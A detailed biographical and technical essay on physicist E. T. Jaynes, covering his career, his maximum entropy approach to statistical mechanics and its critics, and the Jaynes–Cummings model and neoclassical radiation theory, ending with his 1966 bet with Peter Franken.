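# E. T. Jaynes: his career in physics and probability theory

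## Education, wartime work and university posts

Edwin Thompson Jaynes (1922–1998) was an American physicist who spent most of his career at Washington University in St. Louis. His early work was in microwave engineering and the physics of crystals. Physicists know him best for a model of a single atom exchanging energy with light, which he published in 1963 with his former student Fred Cummings. Outside physics, he is known for his work on probability. In two papers of 1957, he derived statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with too many particles to follow one by one, from a general rule for reasoning from incomplete information. For the rest of his life he argued that probability theory is an extension of logic, but he died before finishing the book in which he planned to make the full case.

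### Iowa, radar and graduate school

Jaynes was born in Waterloo, Iowa, and grew up in the small town of Parkersburg. His father, a surgeon, died when Jaynes was very young and left a large library and a piano. In their Physics Today obituary, *Edwin Thompson Jaynes* (2000), his colleagues John Clark, Richard Norberg and Larry Bretthorst traced his lifelong attachment to learning and music to the library and piano. He attended Cornell College, in Iowa, and then the University of Iowa, where he earned a BA in physics in 1942.

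Jaynes went straight into radar work. According to Grandy and Milonni's *Vita and Bibliography of Edwin T. Jaynes* (1993), he first worked at the Sperry Gyroscope Company in New York on Doppler radar, which measures a target's speed from the change in frequency of the returning echo. He then became a naval officer at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where he worked on microwave equipment for "identification friend or foe", the exchange of coded signals that lets a radar operator tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Washington University in St. Louis' *Unpublished Works* lists nine lectures on circuit analysis that he gave at the laboratory in 1945, when he was 22 or 23.

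After his discharge in 1946, Jaynes spent the summer at Stanford with the physicist W. W. Hansen, helping to design the first linear electron accelerator. That autumn he enrolled at Berkeley as a student of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Oppenheimer left in the summer of 1947 to run the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Jaynes transferred to Princeton University.

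Quantum theory treats two electrons as strictly identical, which changes how physicists count their possible arrangements. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, recalled being taught as an undergraduate that because we cannot tell the particles apart, they behave differently than if we could. This bothered him because it seemed to turn a limit on human knowledge into a cause in nature. At Berkeley he heard Oppenheimer give the same argument as a piece of deep wisdom, and was too cowed to object. Jaynes wrote this some forty years later, when he had a worked-out theory of what was wrong with such reasoning, so the memory may be tidier than the experience was.

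### The thesis on barium titanate

Jaynes completed his doctorate at Princeton in 1950 under Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize for his use of symmetry in nuclear and particle physics. His thesis was on ferroelectricity. In most insulating crystals, an electric field pulls the positive and negative charges slightly apart, and they return when the field is removed. A ferroelectric crystal has this separation, called polarization, even without a field, and a strong enough opposing field reverses it. Ferroelectric crystals are named by analogy with magnetized iron, though they need not contain iron.

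For years physicists knew ferroelectricity only in Rochelle salt and then in potassium dihydrogen phosphate and its relatives, all crystals with complicated hydrogen bonding. Barium titanate, which was found to be ferroelectric during the Second World War, has a much simpler structure. Its repeating unit is a cube with barium at the corners, titanium at the centre and an oxygen in the middle of each face. Above about 120 °C the crystal is symmetric and has no permanent polarization. Below that temperature it stretches slightly along one edge of the cube and polarizes in that direction. A theory had to explain which charges move and why they remain displaced.

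The usual explanation began with a feedback. Each ion feels the outside field E and also the field of its polarized neighbours, which in the simplest approximation equals P/3ε₀, where P is the polarization and ε₀ the electric constant. With N ions per unit volume, each of polarizability α (the ease with which a field displaces its charge), this gives

P = Nα(E + P/3ε₀), and therefore P = NαE / (1 − Nα/3ε₀).

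As Nα/3ε₀ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and a tiny field produces a very large polarization. Beyond that point the crystal polarizes on its own, until stiffer forces between the ions stop them from moving further. Leading models of the late 1940s attributed this polarization mainly to the titanium ion, which shifts off centre among the six oxygens around it. X-ray studies put the shift at about 0.16 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but further measurements soon cast doubt on that figure.

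Jaynes titled his thesis *An Electronic Theory of Ferroelectricity*. The first entry in Washington University in St. Louis' *Bibliography* of his work is a 1950 note in *Physical Review* on the displacement of oxygen in barium titanate. In 1953, Princeton University Press published an extensive revision of the thesis as *Ferroelectricity*, a 137-page book and the first in a new physics series.

Later measurements of the local atomic arrangement, reported in *Emergence of long-range order in BaTiO3 from local symmetry-breaking distortions* (2015), show titanium off centre in all the known phases, including the one with no overall polarization. They support a picture in which the shifts are always there and the crystal becomes ferroelectric when they line up. The cause could still lie in the electrons, since a bond between titanium and a neighbouring oxygen may pull the titanium aside, but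 a theory that left the titanium in the middle would be wrong. Jaynes co-wrote a paper on magnetic resonance in barium titanate in 1954 and published one on nonlinear dielectrics in 1955, but the subject does not appear in his later titles.

### Stanford

In 1950 he returned to Stanford, where he divided his time between the Microwave Laboratory and the physics department and rose from instructor to associate professor. He also consulted on magnetic resonance for Varian Associates, a local maker of scientific instruments. In magnetic resonance, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field respond to radio waves at characteristic frequencies. Some of his work for Varian involved statistics. His 1957 report to the company on detecting mines includes a calculation on the general problem of deciding from a noisy signal whether anything is there. By then he had been lecturing on probability and information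 theory for several years.

Jaynes's lectures brought him students. Cummings was looking for a thesis adviser in late 1957 when he saw a notice for a talk by Jaynes. He couldn't tell from the notice what the talk was about, so he went to find out. As Cummings recalled in *Reminiscing about thesis work with E T Jaynes at Stanford in the 1950s* (2013), the subject was maximum entropy, the rule behind Jaynes's 1957 papers, but Jaynes then gave him a thesis problem on the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser. After about two years Jaynes told him, "You have enough, write it up." Cummings thought that if Joseph Eberly, another of Jaynes's doctoral students, had walked into the office fifteen minutes earlier, the Jaynes–Cummings model might now carry Eberly's name. He also named Douglas Scalapino, Baldwin Robertson, Larry Davis and Mike Duggan among the doctoral students of those years.

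Jaynes left Stanford because of a dispute over teaching. The only full account of it is his own, in *A Backward Look to the Future* (1993). He wrote that around 1920 Stanford and several other universities had quietly decided to appoint and promote staff on research alone. Stanford's undergraduates learned of this in the 1950s, and it caused an uproar in the student newspaper. Jaynes sent the physics faculty a private memorandum. He argued that good research also goes on in government and industrial laboratories, but that if universities do not teach science well, nobody will. The administration denied that the policy existed. David Webster, who had chaired the physics department when the policy was introduced, then described it in a published reminiscence that quoted a few lines of the memorandum. Physics students spread the article around the campus.

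Jaynes thought the university might have recovered if large government research grants had not arrived at the same time. A researcher with the right connections now brought in many times his own salary, while the administration counted a good teacher as an expense. Jaynes remembered one holder of a large grant complaining at a faculty meeting that courses were taking up time his graduate students could spend on his research. The department gradually cut its course and language requirements, and Jaynes protested each cut but lost every vote.

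Jaynes at first taught students a smattering of many topics, but he later came to work through a few problems in depth. He thought it hardly mattered which problems he chose, because a student who had once analyzed something properly could do it again alone and could also recognize shallow work by other people.

### St. Louis

In March 1960 Washington University asked whether Jaynes would consider a post. He sat late into the night at the kitchen table of Edward Condon, the department's chairman, and told him what he thought was going wrong at Stanford, naming the people involved.

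Condon had helped bring quantum mechanics to America. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Edward Condon*, he studied it at Göttingen in 1926, wrote an early textbook on it with Philip Morse, and worked on microwave radar during the war. Condon agreed with Jaynes about Stanford and promised that nobody at Washington University would endanger a career by teaching well. Jaynes accepted the offer at a loss of income and moved in September 1960. He wrote that within a year it was obvious to him that the new department was educating scientists better than Stanford. He cited the later success of its students, many of whom became department heads and deans, but this is weak evidence because he gave no comparable count for Stanford. He also wrote that over the next ten years he raised about as much research money as anybody else at Washington University.

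He stayed for the rest of his life, and held the Wayman Crow chair of physics from 1975. The published list of his work has 74 items on a wide range of subjects, including a 1968 piece in *Popular Electronics* on wiring storage batteries in parallel and a 1988 paper on detecting planets around other stars. He also left drafts of a book on the physics of music. In *Physics Today*, his colleagues remembered him as a rather shy man who hosted a weekly gathering of faculty, students and their families at his large house and played the grand piano for them. In *Chasing Ed Jaynes's ghost* (Quantum Frontiers, 2018), the physicist Nicole Yunger Halpern retold a story that Varian, short of cash, had paid Jaynes in stock, which he used to buy the house. She heard it from someone who joined the department long after Jaynes's death, so it is department lore.

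Jaynes retired in 1992 because of a heart attack and died in St. Louis on 30 April 1998 after a long illness. When Yunger Halpern asked for his papers at the university's physics library twenty years later, the student at the desk asked her to spell his name. The university held a centennial symposium for him in October 2024. Yunger Halpern reported in Quantum Frontiers' *Finding Ed Jaynes's ghost* (2024) that the talks ranged from superconducting circuits to fruit-fly embryos.

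### His own verdict in 1993

Jaynes assessed his career in *A Backward Look to the Future*, his contribution to a volume of essays in his honour. He wrote that people ignored or attacked each of his papers for about twenty years before somebody noticed what was in it. Philosophers began examining the 1957 work in 1977. The 1963 paper with Cummings went unread until 1983 and then became, he said, the most cited work in quantum optics. On this schedule, he expected a 1989 paper to find readers in 2009.

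The joke has some truth in it. Cummings also remembered years of silence after 1963, and dated the revival of interest to experiments in 1987. But the rule is loose, because a paper under attack has at least found readers, and the model also had some readers before the revival. Cummings and a student extended it to many atoms in 1968, and Eberly and two colleagues worked out an important consequence in 1980.

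Jaynes wrote bitterly that the greatest mistake of his career had been listening to people who opposed his efforts. He lost several years to discouragement at the height of his powers. He estimated that this delayed his work on probability by about a decade, and whatever he might have added to electrodynamics was probably lost for good. He attributed the criticism to misunderstanding or to loyalty to "dogmas emanating from Copenhagen and Rothamsted". Copenhagen referred to Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Rothamsted to the English agricultural station where Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics. Jaynes advised young scientists to ignore critics unless they could show a specific error of reasoning or a conflict with experiment.

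Jaynes's obituarists confirm that mainstream journals commonly rejected his manuscripts, and that *Physical Review* published the first 1957 paper against its referee's advice. His claim that he had never had "the slightest encouragement" until the last few years is harder to accept, since Condon had recruited him in person and his university had given him a named chair. Whether all the criticism rested on misunderstanding depends on the particular objections, some of which concerned experiments. Jaynes was certain that his view of probability would be universal within a century, but he reported no such success in quantum theory, where experiments would have to settle the question.

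### Two readings of probability

The dispute with Rothamsted turned on what a probability is. On one reading it is a long-run frequency: a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads because about half of a long series of tosses do. The methods built on this reading are frequentist statistics, which Jaynes called "orthodox". On the other reading, Bayesian probability, the number expresses how strongly the information at hand supports a statement, so it can apply to a single case and changes when the information does. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for the change:

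P(H | D, I) = P(H | I) × P(D | H, I) / P(D | I).

H is a hypothesis, D is the new data, I is everything known beforehand, and the bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of H before the data are known. The theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the data if H is true and divides by the overall probability of the data, so H becomes more probable when the data are more likely if H is true than they are overall. Jaynes gave an example of how new information can completely override an earlier probability. The probability of at least eight successes in ten trials is initially 0.46, but the first six trials produce only three successes. The probability is then zero, because at most seven successes are possible.

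## Entropy as a measure of missing information

Bayes' theorem describes how to revise a prior probability but not how to choose one. Symmetry sometimes settles the choice. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces has no reason to favour any of them, and so gives each a probability of 1/6. Symmetry alone is not enough once that person learns that the die's past throws averaged 4.5. In two papers published in 1957, Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle for such cases, which is to choose the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy among all those that fit the available information. He also derived the central formula of statistical mechanics from this principle.

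### Shannon's measure

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a theory of how much information a communication channel can carry. Jaynes found the paper in the Princeton library while he was a graduate student. *Information Physics* (Knuth, 2010) retells the story from lectures Jaynes gave to an oil company in 1956. Jaynes disappeared for about a week, then told anyone who would listen that Shannon's paper was the greatest piece of work since the Dirac equation, which had reconciled quantum mechanics with relativity for the electron. He was astonished that an argument about messages had produced the physicists' "old familiar expression for entropy".

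Others saw the resemblance too, and the physicist Léon Brillouin concluded in 1952 that it was no coincidence, according to *Maximum Entropy* (2009). Most early attempts to use Shannon's work in physics relied on analogy. Physicists thought poorly of them because they produced no new results, as Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. Shannon himself published a short piece in 1956 that urged moderation in applying his theory to other fields. Jaynes wanted a point of view from which the reasoning in the two subjects was the same.

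For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon's measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is zero when one outcome is certain. It is largest when all n possible outcomes are equally probable, and then it equals ln n. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, because its next toss is easier to guess.

Shannon derived the formula from three conditions. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total however a choice is divided into stages. For example, a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made all at once, or by first tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, making a second choice with odds of two to one. Either way, the uncertainty is 1.01 nats. Only Shannon's formula, up to a choice of units, meets all three conditions.

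### The maximum entropy distribution

Suppose that a quantity f has the value fᵢ in outcome i, and that its expectation, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, must equal F. The problem is to make H as large as possible while keeping

Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢfᵢ = F.

Lagrange's method handles such conditions by multiplying each one by an unknown number and subtracting it from the quantity to be maximized:

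L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − λfᵢ = 0, and therefore pᵢ = e^(−1−α) × e^(−λfᵢ).

The first factor is the same for every outcome, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

pᵢ = e^(−λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−λfᵢ).

The remaining unknown, λ, takes the value that makes the expectation equal F. H curves downward everywhere, so it has only one maximum. If only the list of outcomes is known, the λ term drops out and every outcome gets the same probability. *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015) thus recovers the old principle of indifference as a special case.

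Now let the outcomes be the microscopic states of a gas, each a complete specification of what all its particles are doing, and let fᵢ be the energy Eᵢ of state i. Fixing the average energy gives

pᵢ = e^(−Eᵢ/kT) / Z,

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and λ has become 1/kT. This is the canonical distribution, from which physicists calculate the pressure, heat capacity and other bulk properties of matter in equilibrium. J. Willard Gibbs had arrived at it by imagining a vast collection, or ensemble, of copies of the system. *Maximum Caliber* (2017), a review of related methods, describes the ensemble as an artificial construct that lets a physicist read the probabilities as frequencies. Jaynes's derivation has no copies in it.

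The entropy of thermodynamics is older than Shannon's and has a different definition. When a body at temperature T reversibly absorbs a small amount of heat Q, its thermodynamic entropy rises by Q/T, which an experimenter can measure with a thermometer and a calorimeter. Shannon entropy is a pure number defined for any probability distribution, including one over tomorrow's weather. The two are related through the canonical distribution, for which Shannon's formula gives H = ln Z + E/kT, where E is the average energy. If heat raises E by a small amount dE while the energy levels stay fixed, H rises by dE/kT, so kH rises by dE/T, as the thermodynamic entropy does. For other distributions, kH and the thermodynamic entropy need not agree.

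### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the rule with a die in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. A fair die averages 3.5 over a long run. Jaynes asked what probability each face should have on the next throw if we are told only that a particular die has averaged 4.5.

Here fᵢ is the number of spots, so each face's probability is a fixed multiple of the one before. A multiple of about 1.449, which a computer finds by trial, gives an expectation of 4.5. The probabilities from one to six are then 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Their entropy is 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. A distribution that gave probability 1/2 to four and 1/2 to five would also average 4.5, but its entropy is only 0.69. Choosing it would rule out a six, which nothing in the report justifies.

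The result describes what to expect when only the average is known. The real die may be loaded in some other way, and then its sixes will not settle at 34.7 per cent. Jaynes accepted this in the first of the 1957 papers, *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, arguing that such estimates are the best anyone could have made from the information, whether or not they agree with experiment. If a long run of throws disagreed with them, he would infer that the die had some further regularity and add it as a constraint. This makes the principle very hard to refute by throwing dice, and most of its critics have attacked the reasoning behind it.

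### Statistical mechanics as inference

Jaynes's argument in physics rests on four premises.

1. Mechanics determines which microscopic states a system can be in, and the energy of each.
2. An experimenter measures a few bulk quantities, such as energy and volume, which leave an enormous number of microscopic states open.
3. The probability of a microscopic state describes the experimenter's information about the system. It is not a frequency in a collection of copies.
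4. A distribution should take in the measured quantities and assume nothing more, and the one that assumes least is the one with the largest Shannon entropy.

Gibbs's formulas follow. Textbooks usually justified them with additional physical assumptions. One was ergodicity, roughly the idea that an isolated system, left long enough, passes close to every state its energy allows, and another was that all such states are equally probable to begin with. Jaynes concluded in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* that statistical mechanics needs neither assumption. Its physics consists of listing the states correctly, and the rest is ordinary statistical inference. His second paper extended the method to quantum systems, where an array of numbers called a density matrix replaces the list of probabilities.

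Jaynes only partly removed the assumption of equal probabilities. Maximizing entropy treats every listed state alike, so the choice of which states to list takes the place of that assumption. This is a minor drawback for a quantum system in a box, since quantum mechanics supplies a discrete set of states to count.

Some supporters of the method have also criticized the step from "assumes least" to "largest Shannon entropy". Ariel Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) calls the route indirect, because it first finds a measure of uncertainty and then needs a separate argument for maximizing it. Other defenders tried to derive the rule solely from the requirement that different ways of working the same problem give the same answer. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, found that these proofs were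 flawed or assumed too much. A whole family of other entropies satisfies the requirements that are reasonable.

### Uhlenbeck, the referee and Everett

According to a note in the reprint of *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I* (1957), the paper began in 1951 as a private communication to George Uhlenbeck, a leading authority on statistical mechanics, whose support Jaynes hoped to win. By Jaynes's later account, Uhlenbeck firmly rejected its argument, objecting that people differ in how much they don't know, whereas entropy is a definite quantity that can be measured in a laboratory.

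Jaynes framed the unfavourable referee's report from *Physical Review*. In UMSL's *Simplifications from Jaynes '57*, the physicist Phil Fraundorf noted that the referee considered only whether the point of view was new, and did not address Jaynes's claims that his way of reaching it was original and correct.

Hugh Everett read the paper as soon as it came out. He was about to publish his Princeton thesis, the basis of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. He too used information theory in physics, but he thought the paper had flaws. He annotated a page of it (*Hugh Everett marginal notes*, 1957) and explained his objections in a letter to Jaynes dated 11 June 1957. Jaynes argued in his reply of 17 June that their theories were similar, but Everett's comments in the margin of that letter show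 that he was not persuaded.

In October Jaynes sent Everett his opinion of the thesis. The post *E. T. Jaynes and Hugh Everett* on the forum LessWrong quotes him calling it "the logical completion of quantum theory", but objecting that what had worried Einstein still caused trouble in it, in an entirely new way. He was less polite in a later paper on time series, where he wrote that statisticians who treat one real set of data as a sample from an imaginary collection were doing what Everett had done with the whole world. He had the same complaint about Gibbs's ensembles.

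### From averages to expectations

Jaynes's calculation sets the die's average over past throws, 4.5, equal to the number F in the derivation, which is an expectation under a probability distribution. It is fair to ask why the two should be equal. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, pointed out that data can be turned into constraints in several ways, and judged Jaynes's argument for the usual one unsatisfactory.

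Ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not generally make the two numbers equal. If someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely and then sees three heads in four tosses, they will give the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads, although the observed average is 3/4. The difference approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, worked through fifteen dice problems to see how much the number of throws matters. If a single throw has an average of 5, that throw was a five, but the maximum entropy formula still spreads probability over all six faces. If six throws average 6, they were all sixes, and the formula gives a six on the next throw probability 1. Porta Mana would be surprised by six sixes but would not yet conclude that the die could show nothing else. He found the formula's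 predictions too extreme even after twelve throws, but reasonable for very large numbers of throws.

Jaynes replied to Bayesian critics that they had confused two kinds of statement. An observed average is a statement about events and should be handled with Bayes' theorem, whereas a constraint is a statement about the distribution itself and cannot be used in Bayes' theorem on the same space of outcomes. The distinction is fair, but the die problem supplies an observed average, which by this reasoning calls for Bayes' theorem rather than maximum entropy. The two methods can agree, but this does little to resolve the difficulty. Davis (2015), in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints*, derived the maximum entropy distributions by Bayesian updating without mentioning entropy, but he took the constraint on expectations as his evidence, so his derivation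 does not address Uffink's question of how that constraint is justified.

A better defence of the principle relies on large samples. Building partly on a late analysis by Jaynes, Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, derived the maximum entropy answer as an approximation to a full Bayesian calculation. The approximation holds when there are very many throws and the prior over possible biases has a particular shape that favours biases with high entropy. Other priors give different answers, and one standard alternative leads, in the same limit, to maximizing a different entropy. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, likewise obtained Bayesian answers to the die problem that differed radically from Jaynes's. The principle therefore assumes something about which kinds of loaded dice are likely, and that assumption is open to dispute for real dice.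 In a gas, the enormous number of particles removes the small-sample problem, but the assumption about the prior remains.

### Continuous quantities

Shannon's conditions apply to a list of separate outcomes. For a continuous quantity, the obvious substitute is −∫ p ln p dx, but its value depends on how the quantity is described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 centimetres. Maximizing this entropy over the side length gives a uniform distribution, with a probability of 0.50 that the side is under 1.5 centimetres. Maximizing it over the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, makes the volume uniform instead, and the probability that the side is under 1.5 centimetres falls to 0.34.

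Jaynes's answer was to start from a discrete list and let its points crowd together. The density of the points survives in the limit as a function m(x), and the entropy becomes

H = −∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

Changing the variable from side to volume alters p and m together, so the answer stays the same. With no other information, the formula gives p = m, so m is the distribution that represents ignorance. The principle cannot supply m, and Jaynes looked for it in the symmetries of each problem. Crystallographers use his method to work out structures from incomplete X-ray data. Their international union, the IUCr, calls m the "prior prejudice" in its reference tables.

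Some continuous problems have no maximum. If x can be any real number and only its average is known, the formula gives e^(−λx), which grows without limit in one direction and so cannot be a probability distribution. Adding the average of x² as a constraint produces the bell curve, but then adding the average of x³ generally makes the method fail again. In *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008), Neumaier and Westra cite failures like these, and the dependence on m, to argue that maximum entropy is unreliable as a general-purpose tool.

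The philosopher Jon Williamson met a related difficulty in logic. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2024), he wanted to apply Jaynes's rule to statements about "all" and "some" members of an unlimited population, where there may be no single distribution of greatest entropy. He replaced the maximum with a weaker condition, that no other distribution fitting the evidence has greater entropy. He treats the change as an extension of Jaynes's programme, and his title adapts that of a survey Jaynes wrote in 1978.

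### What knowledge has to do with a gas

*Maximum Caliber*, published after Uhlenbeck's death, repeats his objection in almost the same terms: if entropy is about ignorance, whose ignorance is it, and why should it matter in a science where entropy can be measured?

Jaynes gave his fullest answer in a paper on the Gibbs paradox. Removing the partition between equal volumes of two different gases, at the same temperature and pressure, raises the entropy by Nk ln 2, where N is the total number of particles. The increase is the same however slight the difference between the gases, but it is zero if they are identical. Jaynes saw no paradox, because entropy depends on which variables define the state of the gas. If there were two kinds of argon that no present-day chemist could tell apart, a chemist today would rightly assign no entropy increase to mixing them. A later chemist with a substance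 that dissolves only one kind could get useful work out of the mixing, and would rightly assign an increase of Nk ln 2. Each would be correct about the experiments he could do. A calorimeter reading depends on the same choice of variables.

So the ignorance belongs to anyone who describes the gas by those variables. Christopher Fuchs made the same defence in a 1997 letter printed in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, arguing that two physicists working on one experiment will arrive at the same distribution if each is true to what he knows. I think this settles the question of whose ignorance entropy measures.

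Treating entropy as missing information leaves the harder question of why a state of knowledge should predict what a gas does. Jaynes replied that almost every microscopic state that fits the constraint gives the same bulk behaviour, so a physicist can predict that behaviour without knowing which state the gas is in. For a simple gas of 10²² atoms, the canonical distribution puts the typical spread in the total energy at less than one part in a hundred billion. Cosma Shalizi, a critic of the wider programme, accepts the arithmetic. He explains in his notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that for very large systems Gibbs's distribution gives practically the same entropy per particle as Boltzmann's older method of counting states, and is much easier to calculate with.

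Shalizi's explanation makes Gibbs's distribution a convenient calculating device and needs no premise about anyone's knowledge. But "almost every state" means almost every state on the list, counted equally, and a real gas is in only one of them, so the arithmetic doesn't show that this state isn't one of the rare exceptions. Gases are reliably found outside those exceptions because of how they move and how they started out, and no rule of reasoning can guarantee that they will be.

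Jaynes held that if experiment contradicted a careful prediction, the physicist had left out a constraint or listed the wrong states, and the failure would help to show which. His favourite example was the heat capacity of gases. Gibbs's method, applied to the states that classical mechanics allows, gave values that were too high for gases such as oxygen. The inference was sound, but the listed states included vibrations with energies that quantum mechanics forbids.

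## The Jaynes-Cummings model and the dispute over quantized light

Cummings's 1957 thesis problem was to find out how much two theories differ in their predictions for the beam maser. In this device, excited molecules fly through a metal box called a cavity, and each can give up energy to the microwaves inside. Semiclassical theory applies quantum mechanics to the molecule but treats the microwaves as an ordinary wave, with a definite strength at every moment. Quantum electrodynamics (QED), the standard theory of light and matter, also quantizes the field, so a wave of a given frequency gains or loses energy only in fixed amounts, called photons.

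Cummings left Stanford in June 1960 for a new industrial laboratory in Newport Beach, California, where he put his thesis together. A consultant named Jay Singer stopped him in the hall and asked whether he had anything for a special journal issue on quantum electronics, and Cummings gave him the thesis. He put Jaynes's name first, partly because so much of the wording came from a report Jaynes had written for Stanford's Microwave Laboratory. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* published the work in 1963.

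### One atom and one mode of light

The model has a single atom with two energy levels and a single mode of the field, meaning one standing-wave pattern with one frequency. Nothing leaks out of the cavity. The Hamiltonian, the expression for the total energy, is

H = ½ħω₀σ₃ + ħω a†a + ħg(σ₊a + σ₋a†).

The first term is the energy of the atom. σ₃ is +1 when the atom is excited and −1 when it is in its ground state, so the two levels are ħω₀ apart, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In the second term, a†a is the number of photons, each with energy ħω. The third term lets the atom and the field exchange energy at a strength set by g. In it, σ₊a excites the atom and removes a photon, and σ₋a† returns the atom to its ground state and adds a photon.

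A full treatment has two more terms, in which the atom goes to its higher energy state while creating a photon or to its lower one while destroying a photon. Jaynes and Cummings left these terms out, a step physicists call the rotating wave approximation. When ω is close to ω₀ and the coupling is weak, the terms oscillate so fast that their effects nearly average to zero.

It makes the model exactly solvable. An excited atom with n photons can only turn into a ground-state atom with n + 1 photons, and that state can only turn back. The Hamiltonian, in principle an infinite array of numbers, therefore splits into separate 2-by-2 blocks, one for each n:

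| | Excited atom, n photons | Ground-state atom, n + 1 photons |
|---|---|---|
| Excited atom, n photons | ½ħω₀ + nħω | ħg√(n+1) |
| Ground-state atom, n + 1 photons | ħg√(n+1) | −½ħω₀ + (n+1)ħω |

The square root comes from the rule for adding a photon to a mode that already holds n photons. The one state left over, a ground-state atom with no photons, never changes. Cummings joked that he was tempted to call his recollections "Get your name in print: Diagonalize a 2 × 2".

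At resonance, where ω = ω₀, the two diagonal entries are equal and affect only a phase that both states share. Let c₁ be the amplitude for the excited atom and c₂ the amplitude for the ground-state atom, so that the squared size of each gives a probability. Schrödinger's equation becomes

i dc₁/dt = g√(n+1) c₂ and i dc₂/dt = g√(n+1) c₁.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

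d²c₁/dt² = −g²(n+1) c₁,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. If the atom starts excited, then c₁ = cos(g√(n+1)t), and the probability that it is still excited at time t is

P = cos²(g√(n+1)t).

With no photons at the start, P = cos²(gt). All the atom's energy has moved to the field by t = π/2g and returned to the atom by t = π/g. With three photons the square root is 2, so the exchange is twice as fast and the first transfer is complete at t = π/4g. Quantizing the field makes a difference even when n = 0. An ordinary wave of zero strength would have no effect on the atom, but in this model the "+1" under the square root means that the atom emits into an empty cavity.

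The states of definite energy in each block, now called dressed states, are equal mixtures of its two members, and their energies differ by 2ħg√(n+1). Milonni (1993), in *Source Theory of Vacuum Field Effects*, thought the 1963 paper was the first to use dressed states for a two-state atom.

### Neoclassical theory

Jaynes drew a different lesson from the comparison. Semiclassical theory came close to the quantum answers even with only one or a few photons in the field, provided that the molecule and the field could act on each other. It even gave the same rate as QED for spontaneous emission, the decay of an excited atom with no light shining on it. *The Jaynes-Cummings model and its descendants* (Larson and Mavrogordatos, 2022) quotes Jaynes and Cummings's suggestion that the extended theory deserved independent status and the name "neoclassical".

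The Jaynes-Cummings model is a small piece of QED, the theory that Jaynes's favoured neoclassical theory was meant to replace. Neoclassical theory has quantum atoms but no photons. It describes light with Maxwell's classical equations and treats the electron's wave function as an actual cloud of charge whose motion produces the light.

His reasons went back to Princeton in the late 1940s, where he heard Einstein lecture. In *Probability in Quantum Theory* (1990), Jaynes recalled Einstein calling it a delusion to think of electrons and fields as independent things. Jaynes inferred that physicists who quantize the matter and then quantize the field separately are doing the same job twice. They also add infinitely many variables, which he suspected were a source of the infinities in QED calculations.

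The idea had a precedent. Marlan Scully and Murray Sargent pointed out in *The concept of the photon*, published in Physics Today, that Gregor Wentzel had explained the photoelectric effect in 1927 without quantizing light. Most optical phenomena known at the time could be treated the same way. But Scully and Sargent also objected that neoclassical theory, taken literally, violates the uncertainty principle even for matter.

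### An atom balanced on its head

Neoclassical theory makes one very odd prediction. An atom wholly in one energy level has a motionless charge cloud. In a mixture of two levels the cloud swings back and forth and radiates like a tiny antenna, with a power proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the weight of the excited level. Ackerhalt, Eberly and Knight (1972) compared the resulting decay with that of QED. In terms of p, the two laws are

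neoclassical: dp/dt = −A p(1 − p)

QED: dp/dt = −A p,

where A is the usual decay rate. For a weakly excited atom, 1 − p is nearly 1 and the laws agree. For a perfectly excited atom, p = 1 and the neoclassical rate is zero, so the atom stays excited until something disturbs it.

In Physics Today's *Neoclassicism challenges QED* (1972), Jaynes compared this atom to an upside-down pendulum. He said that no experimenter had ever put an atom in exactly the excited state, and that the slightest disturbance would start the decay. The theory then doesn't predict atoms that never radiate, but it still predicts a delay. If the lower level begins with a weight of one in a hundred, p takes 4.6 lifetimes (each 1/A) to fall to one half, and if it begins with one in a million, p takes 13.8. QED gives about 0.7 lifetimes in both cases.

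Jaynes's former student Joseph Eberly and two co-authors traced the difference to a single step. Semiclassical theory replaces the average of a product with the product of the two averages, which drops the correlations between the atom and the field that QED includes. Restoring those correlations removes the balance point.

### The bet with Franken

At a conference in Rochester, New York, in 1966, Jaynes questioned whether QED was necessary. "Physics goes forward on the shoulders of doubters, not believers," he said. Peter Franken of the University of Michigan bet him $50 that he could not use neoclassical theory to calculate either the Lamb shift or the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron within ten years. The Lamb shift is a small energy difference between two levels of hydrogen that the older theory had predicted to be equal. The anomalous moment is the roughly 0.1 per cent by which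 the electron's magnetism exceeds the value from Dirac's equation. These were QED's best-known successes. Willis Lamb, who had measured the Lamb shift, held the money.

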